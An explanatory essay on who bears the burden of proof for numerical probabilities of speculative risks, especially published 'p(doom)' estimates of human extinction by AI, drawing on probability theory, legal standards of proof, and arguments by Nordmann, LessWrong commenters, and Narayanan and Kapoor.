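# The burden of proof for numerical probabilities of speculative technologies

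## What is the dispute about?

Some people assign numerical probabilities to the effects of speculative technologies, which are technologies that do not yet exist or whose claimed effects nobody has observed. The best-known figures concern advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some people cite them to ask for attention, money or legislation. Critics reply that people should disregard such a figure until its author shows that it is reliable. Defenders reply that somebody has to set priorities in the meantime, and that a person who declines to give a number still makes a judgement about the risk but does not disclose it. The two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply reasons. If the side with that duty supplies none, the other side may keep its position.

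A case from September 2026 has all the parts. Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He wrote on the social network X that AI could kill all humans, and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, the figure was his own and not the company's, it concerned future systems, and he called the risk from present models low. The following week Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, asked what stood behind the 10%. In her view the figure sounds scientific, lends authority to an otherwise wild claim, and has no data under it. (She also gave the deadline as 2030, although the post allowed a decade. The terms of a forecast drop away quickly once people start repeating it.)

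Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, often shortened to "p(doom)", vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Some speakers mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, so these are not all estimates of the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on neural networks, has given 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone who offers such an estimate is guessing. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports a BBC interview in which Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford asks what a sensible estimate would look like.

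### Probability and the grading of forecasts

"Probability" commonly means either a frequency or a credence. If 50 of a city's 1,000 drivers crash in a year, the frequency of crashes is 5%. A credence is a person's degree of belief, stated as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain tomorrow should regard $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Hubinger's 10% can only be a credence, because there is no set of comparable cases in which to count how often advanced AI led to extinction. The number alone doesn't show whether a credence is based on years of evidence or on a mood.

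Forecasters often base their credence about a single case on the frequency in a reference class, which is a set of past cases. Their credence can depend on which class they choose. If 5% of all drivers in a city crash but 9% of those under 25 do, the forecaster has to choose which frequency to use for a 22-year-old driver, who belongs to both classes.

A prior is the probability that a claim has before anyone considers the evidence under discussion. If ten in a million start-ups grow to the size of Google, the prior for a founder's claim that theirs will is 1 in 100,000. Evidence multiplies the odds by a number called the Bayes factor. A business plan that is 100 times as likely to come from a future Google as from any other start-up raises the probability to about 1 in 1,000, which is much higher but still low. The start-up comparison comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative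 AI*, which treats a burden of proof as a prior that further evidence has to overcome.

People care about small probabilities because of expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of losing $1,000, with nothing lost otherwise, has an expected value of minus $100. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save over eight million lives in expectation. That is 0.001 times a world population of a little over eight billion. The figure assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points; a relative cut of 0.1% to a 10% risk would save only a tenth as many lives. If the true effect of the mathematicians' work were a thousand times smaller than supposed, the eight million would shrink to about eight thousand. Multiplying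 a tiny probability by a huge stake makes it matter but doesn't make it more trustworthy, so critics demand justification for the probability.

Two established ways to grade forecasts are calibration and scoring rules. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster calls 50 events 20% likely, about ten of them happen. A scoring rule is a formula for grading a forecast against the outcome. The Brier score, a common one, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, so for something that happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 and beats a forecast of 0.2, which scores 0.64. Both methods need many outcomes, and an extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts. If the decade passes without one, Hubinger's 10% will score 0.01 and a rival's 1%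 will score 0.0001, but that single outcome will be little evidence of which of them judged the evidence better.

### Burden and standard of proof

In court, the burden of proof usually lies on the party who brings the claim, and the claim fails if that party does not meet it. The standard of proof sets how strong the reasons must be to meet that burden. Chief Justice Warren Burger explains in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that this standard divides the risk of a mistaken verdict between the parties and reflects how much the decision matters. In an ordinary dispute over money, the claimant must show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and the two sides share the risk of error about equally. Allegations of fraud, or a government's attempt to deport someone, can require "clear and convincing" evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a rule that the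 U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) traces at least to the country's early years.

*Addington* itself was about a forecast. Texas wanted to confine Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was mentally ill and disputed only the testimony of two psychiatrists that he was probably dangerous. The Supreme Court thought "more likely than not" too weak a standard, because a person who stands to lose his liberty should not share the risk of error equally with the state. It also declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric prediction is so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard, and people who desperately need care would go without it. The Court chose a standard between the two.

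Outside the law, too, the standard of proof depends on the stakes. In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) describe a man who comes to clean his brother's gutters and finds his own ladder too short. He needs good evidence that his brother's ladder is safe before he climbs it, but he can decide not to climb without any evidence that it is unsafe. They trace this unevenness to expected utility, which is expected value with outcomes weighted by how much they matter to the person deciding. Let *b* be the benefit of clean gutters, *c* the harm of a fall, and *p* the man's credence that the ladder is sound. Climbing is worthwhile when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a fall is 999 times as bad as clean gutters are good, he needs a credence above 0.999. If the harm and benefit are equal, he needs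 a credence above only 0.5.

The man loses almost nothing by staying on the ground, but society might lose a great deal by forgoing a useful technology or by building a dangerous one. People who agree on the formula can therefore choose such different values for *b* and *c* that they put the burden of proof on opposite sides.

Philosophers of argument usually treat the burden of proof as something that arises in conversation. Bodlović (2020) broadly describes it as an obligation to support one's position once an opponent challenges it. Rhode (2017) defends a strict version, "dialogical egalitarianism", on which a speaker must support or retract any assertion that somebody questions. On the rival view, foundationalism, some propositions are exempt from that duty. Under Rhode's rule, Shendruk's question is enough to put the burden on Hubinger.

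A person can have good evidence without having to present it, and Aijaz and colleagues distinguish two duties. The epistemic burden, which they call attitudinal, concerns what would justify belief. It is the duty to *possess* enough evidence for the attitude one takes. The dialectical burden is the duty to *provide* evidence to other people while settling a question. They compare this to a visa, which a foreign visitor must always have but must show only at certain desks.

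Aijaz and colleagues argue that when truth is the only aim, the epistemic burden is always equal on both sides, because a credence should match the evidence and whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers that of its denial by the same amount. Critics of p(doom) sometimes overlook that this burden applies to their own estimates too. According to Scribner, the AI researcher Yann LeCun says that any guess about doom is a wild one, but also that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The second claim is a judgement of probability, so it needs evidence just as an estimate of 10% does. Saying that a number "counts for nothing" can mean that listeners should keep their previous credence or that they should treat the risk as zero, but the number's lack of support justifies only the first.

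The dialectical burden is often uneven even among people who want only the truth, since nobody has time to examine everything. A person who makes a startling claim should give some reason why it merits attention, although much less than proof may be enough, such as an expert's word. When a recognised authority speaks on his own subject, the burden typically moves to the challenger. Hubinger is an authority on alignment research, but Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a job title cannot make the 10% an expert estimate, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. Access to evidence is another reason to look to the insider first. Tax authorities ask taxpayers to document their income because the taxpayers already have the papers, and Aijaz and colleagues generalise that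 whoever holds the evidence can share it more easily than others can find it. To the extent that a laboratory's staff rely on results that outsiders cannot see, they have a greater duty to show them, even if their own belief is fully justified.

### Four things a number might be used for

"An unsupported number should count for nothing" combines four claims: the number should not change anyone's beliefs, receive attention, affect how money is spent, or justify compulsion, meaning laws that bind people who disagree. Each use is more serious than the one before, and the critic's case against it is easier to make, since it takes much less argument to show that a guess should not justify a law than to show that it should not affect what people believe.

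A probability stated without an argument can still be weak evidence. A listener whose credence in the catastrophe is 1% might read Hubinger's post, which puts it at 10%. If she thinks a researcher in his position is twice as likely to write such a post if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not, her Bayes factor is 2, and her credence should rise to about 2%. It should stay at 1% only if she thinks the post equally likely in either case, which can happen when a forecaster has other motives. Harford retells the story of Louis XI's astrologer, who expected the king to have him killed and foretold that he would die three days before the king. He made the prophecy to save his life, so it was no evidence of when either man would die. Harford thinks that people also make forecasts to get attention, build a reputation or make conversation. The more a listener suspects such motives, the closer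 her Bayes factor is to 1.

People can investigate a risk without first deciding how likely it is. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety while saying that he did not know how worried he ought to be. He wanted as many people as possible thinking seriously about the question because the stakes were so high. In this case, uncertainty about the probability is the reason to study it. But people can attend to only so many risks. Harford complains that talk of AI doom distracts people from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and Gowers himself had until recently worried more about the climate.

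Competing uses are easier to see when the resource is money, because a grant for one purpose can't be spent on another. A funder who puts no trust in an estimate may still pay to have it checked. If a $1 million study has a 10% chance of averting a $20 million mistake, it is worth $2 million in expectation. Economists call this expected improvement in a decision the value of information, though the 10% also has to be defended. An accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a good decision. Harford describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what form the computers would take. Their figures could have been right and the company would still have been preparing for the wrong market.

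Compulsion differs from all of these because the people it burdens cannot decline. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) draw the line there in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, accepting such forecasts in academic and private use but objecting to them in public policy. Someone else might think a number justifies an afternoon's reading but not a grant. Another person might dismiss every published p(doom) and still favour a policy that others defend with those numbers, such as a law requiring companies to report accidents, because the law would be worth having whether the risk was 10% or nil.

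### What "shown to be reliable" can mean

Critics who ask for a reliable number may be asking for any of three things.

The mildest demand is to see the reasoning behind the number. Hubinger gave some. According to Financial Express, he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to find one. That is a reason to worry, but it fits 3% or 40% as well as it fits 10%, so a critic can fairly ask how he got from the reason to the figure.

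A stronger demand is that the probability come from a method that works in general. An insurer can price a policy for a driver it has never insured because the same procedure has worked reasonably well for thousands of others. The difficulty is deciding whether a new case is similar enough to the cases where the method has worked.

The third demand is for a record of accuracy, and Gold's objection is of this type. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting, but notes that this method is poorly suited to a prediction that everyone will die. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast damage from AI, ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The smaller losses can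 be observed, and accuracy in forecasting them might be some evidence of accuracy about the larger ones. The project's probabilities for the death of a tenth of humanity are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

A probability can be supported by reasoning, a track record or a tested method, and each can exist without the others. A new die has no record, but its symmetry is a good reason to give each face one chance in six. A tipster may pick winners for years without being able to explain how. An actuary in her first week has a sound method but no record of her own. A listener might reasonably ask for the reasoning before giving up an afternoon because of a forecast, and for a tested method before accepting a law based on one. A listener who accepts only a record of correctly predicted human extinctions has set a standard that no forecaster could meet, however large the risk is.

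## Why should a number need support before it counts?

Critics demanded support for speculative forecasts long before newspapers printed lists of p(doom) estimates, but their reasons have shifted. In 2007 a philosopher complained that such forecasts waste attention. In 2010 members of an internet forum asked to see the calculations behind them, and in 2024 two computer scientists argued that a guess cannot justify a law.

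### From "if" to "then"

Some enthusiasts expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, to make people immortal or connect minds directly to machines, and ethicists had begun to debate who would have a right to these things. In *If and Then*, the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected to the way such debates start. A speaker describes a technology that might exist one day, then, in the same sentence, treats it as certain by naming a consequence that needs attention now.

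One of Nordmann's examples concerns ageing. If doctors could ever stop people from ageing, it would be fair to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Nordmann thinks some advocates shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research will succeed in a relevant time is complicit in murder. That claim implies a duty to support the research however unlikely it is to work. The advocates in this example give no probability. If they had to state one, such as 1%, their listeners would at least notice that the argument still depended on the treatment becoming possible, so Nordmann's complaint is partly an argument for explicit numbers.

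Trend lines can also hide the "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let completely paralysed patients spell words through electrodes. In 2002 patients could transmit 2 bits a minute, and four years later they managed 40, or five letters. According to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might bring the speed of natural speech by 2020. That phrase could mean adding the same amount every year, which would give about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or growing twentyfold every four years, which would give more than a million. Speech at 150 words a minute needs roughly 6,000 bits, at eight bits a letter and five letters a word. Asking for the calculation would have quickly shown that the first reading falls short of the target by a factor of about 35 and the second overshoots it by a factor of more than 200.

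Nordmann contrasts these forecasts with global warming. He says politicians and the public first convinced themselves that the warming trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for remedies. Anyone who wanted action had to produce evidence. He accuses the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord of reversing this burden of proof. They had suggested that much opposition to making people cleverer may come from status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things as they are. Nordmann complains that people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future must now show that they don't have this bias.

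Nordmann makes a similar charge about AI. Bostrom had written that it seems at least as unwarranted to assume that AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. According to Nordmann, Bostrom infers from a lack of certainty that both outcomes are equally probable. That reading is uncharitable, because Bostrom concluded only that people should consider a possibility, which takes far less evidence than claiming it is as likely as not. Nordmann still has a point, because countless possibilities haven't been ruled out, and that alone can't show that one of them deserves more attention than the rest.

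Nordmann argues that ethical concern is scarce and "must not be squandered on incredible futures". This argument holds even if nobody has committed a fallacy. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, describes it in terms of opportunity cost. Nordmann wanted ethicists to look less at machines that people might one day control by thought and more at deep-brain stimulation, which could already alter a patient's movements and moods at the flick of a switch.

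The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the worry about speculation was a distraction. She argued that if ethicists refused to discuss whatever seemed too speculative, science would progress without ethical guidance and ethicists would have to give up some of their most important projects. In her view, they should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable. Sometimes that will be an unlikely danger, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends preparing for very unlikely outcomes if they are bad enough.

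The scarcity of ethicists' time supports Roache at least as well as it supports Nordmann. Suppose that a month of an ethicist's work on a present problem prevents 10 units of harm, while a month on a speculative technology would prevent 2,000 units if the technology ever arrived. The speculative work is the better choice if the probability of arrival is 1%, because it then prevents 20 units in expectation, but not if the probability is 0.1%, when it prevents only 2. The right choice depends on the probability, and it matters more the scarcer the ethicist's time is. Nordmann therefore cannot dismiss a future as "incredible" without roughly estimating its probability. Roache's rule needs the same estimate, plus an estimate of the harm prevented, which is no easier to defend.

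Nordmann might refuse to do the calculation at all. He says that people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation without studying the imagined future, for instance by checking whether anyone now funds research based on it. Advanced AI would now pass that test, since large companies openly spend money on building it. But he would still have ethicists examine what those companies now promise and assume, rather than the forecast consequences.

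It is also unclear how scarce ethical concern is. A dramatic scenario may attract people who would otherwise have done no ethics at all, in which case it takes little attention from other problems, and Nordmann offers no evidence about how often this happens. But people who try to imagine a technology decades ahead often imagine the wrong one, and their conclusions may then be useless. Speculation can still have some benefits when it gets the technology wrong. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that it can bring out neglected values, suggest new ways to frame an issue and prompt questions that nobody would otherwise raise. Nordmann accepts something close to this. He says philosophers take their strange thought experiments seriously enough to learn from them but not seriously enough to believe them. He therefore objects to presenting speculation as foresight, not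 to speculation itself.

### Requests for the working

In November 2010 a similar dispute began on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. It concerned the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are compatible with human welfare. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had used the name "Scary Idea" for the institute's claim that building advanced AI without a provably friendly design would almost certainly lead to disaster. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, XiXiDu (2010) asked believers in the Scary Idea to state their probabilities and explain how they had arrived at those numbers rather than others.

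XiXiDu, a pseudonymous forum user, agreed that the institute should exist and that people should support it, but objected that outsiders could not reassess its estimates without the variables and formulas behind them. XiXiDu held up the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok as a model, since they had explained why they thought asteroid deflection was important. XiXiDu also warned against basing calls for action on reasonable but unproven hypotheses.

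In the comments, a user called David_Gerard put the complaint more sharply. He illustrated a "common conversational pattern" with an invented dialogue in which a sceptic asks how someone obtained a probability for friendly AI, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), nanobots or antigravity. The other person answers that it came from Bayesian calculations. The sceptic asks to see at least part of them and gets no reply. Gerard adds that putting a number "out of thin air" into a formula produces another such number.

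The user jimrandomh conceded most of this. He wrote that the probabilities had no mathematics behind them because the best ones available came from human intuition. He said a forecaster could break the problem into pieces and estimate each one, but only to within an order of magnitude, and there would be no data until the danger had either destroyed humanity or passed. He suspected that the institute withheld its numbers because they would give people who had already made up their minds something to attack. Michael Vassar thought the kind of paper XiXiDu wanted would not be useful, though he invited XiXiDu to write one. Carl Shulman said he would try to write up the rough calculations that motivated him.

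XiXiDu then asked for less, saying that the estimates did not have to withstand academic peer review. A formula would be enough if readers could put in their own values, work out their own probabilities, and compare AI with dangers such as global warming. XiXiDu asked whether, without such a procedure, people should worry equally about occultists who try to summon supernatural powers.

Michael Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* contains a formula of this kind. The Singularity is a hypothetical period of explosive progress driven by machines more intelligent than people. Let *A* be the arrival of human-level AI within 100 years, *C* the Singularity, and *B* a step between them. Then

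p(*C*) = p(*C*|*B*) × p(*B*|*A*) × p(*A*),

where p(*B*|*A*) means the probability of *B* if *A* happens. The formula is exact only if *C* cannot happen without *B*, nor *B* without *A*. If there are other routes to *C*, the product leaves them out and is too low. A reader who puts each of the three probabilities at 0.9 gets about 73%, and a reader who puts each at 0.3 gets 2.7%. They differ by a factor of 3 at every step and by a factor of 27 at the end.

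These outputs come from guesses, as Gerard would point out. But the formula shows the two readers which guesses they disagree about, so they can look for evidence on one step at a time. It also exposes some errors of reasoning. *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* estimates the chance of revival from a list of things that could go wrong, including the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of the cryonics company. Since a collapse would probably bankrupt the company too, a reader who estimated the two separately would count some disasters twice. The author avoids this by estimating the chance of bankruptcy in a world where society has *not* collapsed, and a sceptic can check that reasoning without trusting any of the numbers.

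Such a formula can't make one person's number more authoritative than another's. Readers who supply their own estimates learn what follows from their beliefs, and if those beliefs are poor, the result will be too. That may be enough for someone deciding what to read or where to donate, but it gives people with different estimates no reason to accept that person's answer.

Goertzel agreed that somebody should write the argument out, but expected the result to disappoint both sides. The premises would be too uncertain for anyone to conclude confidently either that advanced AI without a provably friendly design would almost certainly be disastrous or that it would not. Another commenter defended unsupported numbers by quoting Michael Anissimov, who argued that experts who say "pretty likely" also express a probability, but in a form that nobody can record and check. He was right that a number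 is easier to check later, but that doesn't tell a listener how much to trust it when it is given.

Showing the reasoning behind a probability can raise a reassuring number, as well as lower a frightening one as critics often expect. The physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% before anyone had produced one. His team achieved one in 1942, but that alone does not refute his estimate, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* argues that the estimate was too low because nothing physicists knew in the 1930s made a chain reaction improbable. If so, a colleague who had asked Fermi for a physical reason for so low a figure might have found that he had none.

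### The argument about government

The LessWrong critics wanted to know whether to believe the institute and support its work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked what a government may do with such a number. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, begin by imagining that they had announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Nobody would take this seriously without evidence, they say, yet policymakers hear estimates of AI extinction without asking for any. Their argument has four premises:

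1. A probability has no authority of its own.
2. A forecaster can support one by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by judgement.
3. For human extinction by AI, there is no suitable reference class, no reliable theory and no tested judgement.
4. A state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons that they could accept.

They conclude that governments should not base policy on the existing estimates.

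A number has no authority in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor need, because a policymaker who cites "10%" has not yet given a reason. The number can still be weak evidence, but in the alien example a listener learns almost nothing from it, because she has no reason to think that two computer scientists know more about aliens than she does. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that people find a risk more credible when somebody quantifies it, because they are used to probabilities that come from some grounded method. An expert expresses a vague fear as a precise-looking figure, which a policymaker then converts back into a vague fear. Experts were bewildered when Lina Khan, then head of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

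Induction is the usual way to estimate a risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that its reliability is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate for a driver might change by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough to set a price. Geopolitics is harder. In 2015 a forecaster could have compared a Greek exit from the eurozone to failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have proposed comparisons to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

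"Anything" is too strong if good and poor comparisons differ only in degree. A poor comparison should then move a credence less than a good one, but it may still move it. It can also help with part of a question. The industrial revolution might indicate how fast societies adopt a powerful technology, even though it is no guide to whether machines would obey their owners. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record on them. But a milestone may be a poor measure of what AI can do. Over 1,300 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus had together put a 96% probability on "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which in their view is little evidence of whether AI could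 even replace workers.

### How asteroids differ

Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of that risk. To produce them, scientists use thousands of observed small impacts to work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, then extend this relation to energies that nobody has observed. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the sky for a prolonged period and ruin agriculture worldwide. They then use the extended relation to estimate how often impacts of that size should occur.

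Here is an example of the method with invented numbers. Suppose that impacts with at least one unit of energy happen once a year, that impacts become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy, and that a catastrophe takes a million units. A million is six tenfold steps, so such an impact should occur about once in a million years, and the risk over a century is about 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that the scientists are slightly wrong, and impacts become only eight times rarer at each step. Eight to the sixth power is about 262,000, so the risk is almost four times as high. Such an error matters, but a critic can find it, calculate its effect and collect more data to correct it.

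Several AI forecasters have tried something similar for part of their problem, estimating how much computing power human-level AI would need. They assumed that it would need about as many computations as a human brain performs, and then estimated that number. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids. Even if the assumptions were correct, they would help predict when human-level AI will arrive, but not whether people could control it. Nobody has an equation for calculating the frequency of extinction from the frequency of minor failures in AI systems.

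A reader commenting on the essay pointed out another difference between asteroids and AI. Scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids as if humanity would do nothing about it, then estimate how much a deflection programme would reduce it. AI poses no risk unless people build it, and the companies that build it also try to make it controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecaster who says "10%" may be assuming today's safety efforts, much greater ones or none. A legislator needs to know which to judge how much a law would change the risk. Forecasters could state the level of effort they assume and give one probability with the law and another without it, so the commenter went too far in concluding that probabilities were useless here. Both probabilities would still need support.

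Every estimate of a rare catastrophe contains some judgement, but estimates of AI risk depend on it more than estimates of asteroid risk do. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's advice to allow for errors in one's own assessments of risk. They infer that any forecaster who follows it must end up with a guess, because no model can give the probability that it is wrong. That reasoning applies to asteroids too. Suppose a model puts some risk at 1 in 10,000, and a scientist sees a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case she would put the risk at 10%. Her overall estimate is about 1 in 900, and nine-tenths of it comes from her guess about the model. Physics can give her good grounds to make the 1% much smaller, whereas a forecaster of AI has little except judgement for the most important steps.

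### Judgement without a record

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might still ask people to trust her record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument in geopolitics, where forecasters have shown measurable skill. But skill in one subject may not carry over to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, few people would change their minds. Nobody has a record on human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that even a long record on other questions would hardly reveal a tendency to overestimate the probability of very rare events.

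Narayanan and Kapoor also point to how widely the estimates differ. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. The experts' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart of the results. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations and found ordinary speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

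Disagreement on this scale proves that many of the forecasters are far from the truth, whatever it is, but not that all of them are equally uninformed. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this when they say that anyone who gives the numbers any weight should prefer the superforecasters' estimates, because past research found superforecasters more accurate than subject experts. But if a track record in other fields is a reason to prefer one group's estimates here, it must carry over at least a little. They could answer that the record helps rank the two groups but doesn't show that either group's estimate is close to the truth, which a government would need it to show.

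They praise the tournament for publishing its reasoning and say that policymakers should ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' opinions. The tournament provided much of what XiXiDu had asked for in 2010, but once they could see the reasoning, they judged it too weak.

### What a state owes its citizens

Unlike the earlier arguments, this one appeals to legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor say that someone who publishes odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation because people can ignore the odds, whereas citizens can't ignore a law. They cite a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They add that explanation matters even more when a policy is burdensome and the burden falls unevenly. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which developers release for anyone to use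 and modify. The people who benefit from such models would have to make a sacrifice because of a speculative future risk.

This principle is most familiar from disputes about religion and morality, in which no experiment could show who is right, but the dispute over AI looks different. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, it compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments by different speakers, and the system classed 82% of the pairs as contradictory. The speakers differed mainly about causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do at present, but they disagree about such things as how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.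 Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and what they said may differ from their private reasons. Still, the result suggests that the two sides share the relevant values and could in principle settle much of their disagreement with evidence.

That weakens the appeal to legitimacy without defeating it. If a government could never act on a factual claim that some reasonable people reject, it could not regulate a chemical while any competent toxicologist disagreed. The principle has to let officials act on disputed evidence, provided they can show citizens the evidence and explain why they find one side more convincing. *Addington* let a state act on uncertain psychiatric predictions on much the same terms, but the man facing commitment could dispute the psychiatrists' testimony. Citizens cannot challenge a p(doom) in this way when it is given without evidence or reasoning.

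The principle also depends little on whether a belief is stated as a number. Suppose a minister replaces "there is a 10% chance of extinction" with "extinction is a serious possibility" and proposes the same restriction. The belief is just as controversial, and the citizen has even less to examine. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement warned of extinction without giving a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement, though they compliment the center on its bluntness. By their standard, a government that relied on the statement would owe the same explanation as one that relied on a percentage.

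### What remains of the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with people who defend probabilities for unique events. They call their own objection empirical, so better evidence could in theory answer it. Both the 2024 essay and the 2026 version exempt academic and private forecasts from their conclusion.

The defensible claim is that nobody has yet justified a particular probability of extinction by AI well enough for a government to restrict people's freedom because of it. This claim is compatible with a high risk, and it gives philanthropists no reason to stop funding safety research. It also doesn't cover all public policy, despite the paper's title. Paying for research or preparing for an emergency restricts citizens' freedom much less than a ban does, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts need less justification when a policy's stakes are lower.

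Their demand is also harder to apply when an advocate of restriction defends a range. Suppose a law would be worth its costs if the risk were above 1 in 1,000. Its supporters would need to show only that the risk exceeds that threshold, without choosing between 3% and 30%. This should be easier than defending an exact figure, but they would still be making a claim about probability. A quarter of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave estimates that looked like zero on the chart, so the law's supporters would have to explain why those forecasters were wrong.

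## Can an event that has never happened have a meaningful probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to probabilities for one-off events as such. Other critics think a probability is meaningless when there are no past cases to count. Defenders answer that it expresses a credence, or degree of belief, which is meaningful even without past cases.

### Credences as betting prices

In works published in 1931 and 1937, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied credences to bets. On this account, a person's credence in a claim is the highest price she would pay for a ticket that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A single outcome settles the bet, so this account does not require repeated trials.

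Some combinations of prices guarantee a loss, and philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person whose credence is 0.51 in a claim and also 0.51 in its denial. She would pay $1.02 for the two tickets together. Exactly one of them will pay out $1, so she loses 2 cents. If the two credences add up to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead of selling them. Someone who puts extinction at 0.1 and survival at 0.8 would sell both tickets for 90 cents and then owe $1.

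The argument shows that credences should be consistent, but not that they are accurate. Yampolskiy's 99.99% probability of extinction is consistent as long as he gives survival 0.01%. Someone who swapped the two figures would also be consistent, and no bookmaker could be certain of profiting from either of them.

A ticket that pays out on human extinction is also useless, because its owner will be dead. Two people can still bet on extinction if the person who thinks it more likely is paid first. Suppose a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 1% gives $95 to a worrier who puts it at 10%, and the worrier promises to pay back $100 in ten years if they are alive. The worrier expects to repay $90 on average and the sceptic expects to receive $99, so both think they have a good deal. In practice the sceptic could earn more than $5 by leaving the $95 in a bank, and the terms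 people accept would depend on interest rates and their need for cash as well as their credences.

Philosophers still disagree about what the Dutch book argument achieves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing, which has led to much confusion about what he meant to prove. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) argues that the Dutch book argument fails, along with other arguments that judge attitudes by the choices they lead to. One worry is that a person with inconsistent credences can keep her money by not betting. Some defenders reply that the loss is only a symptom of the inconsistency. Two tickets that together are certain to pay $1 are worth $1, and a person who values them together at $1.02 has contradictory opinions even if nobody offers her a bet.

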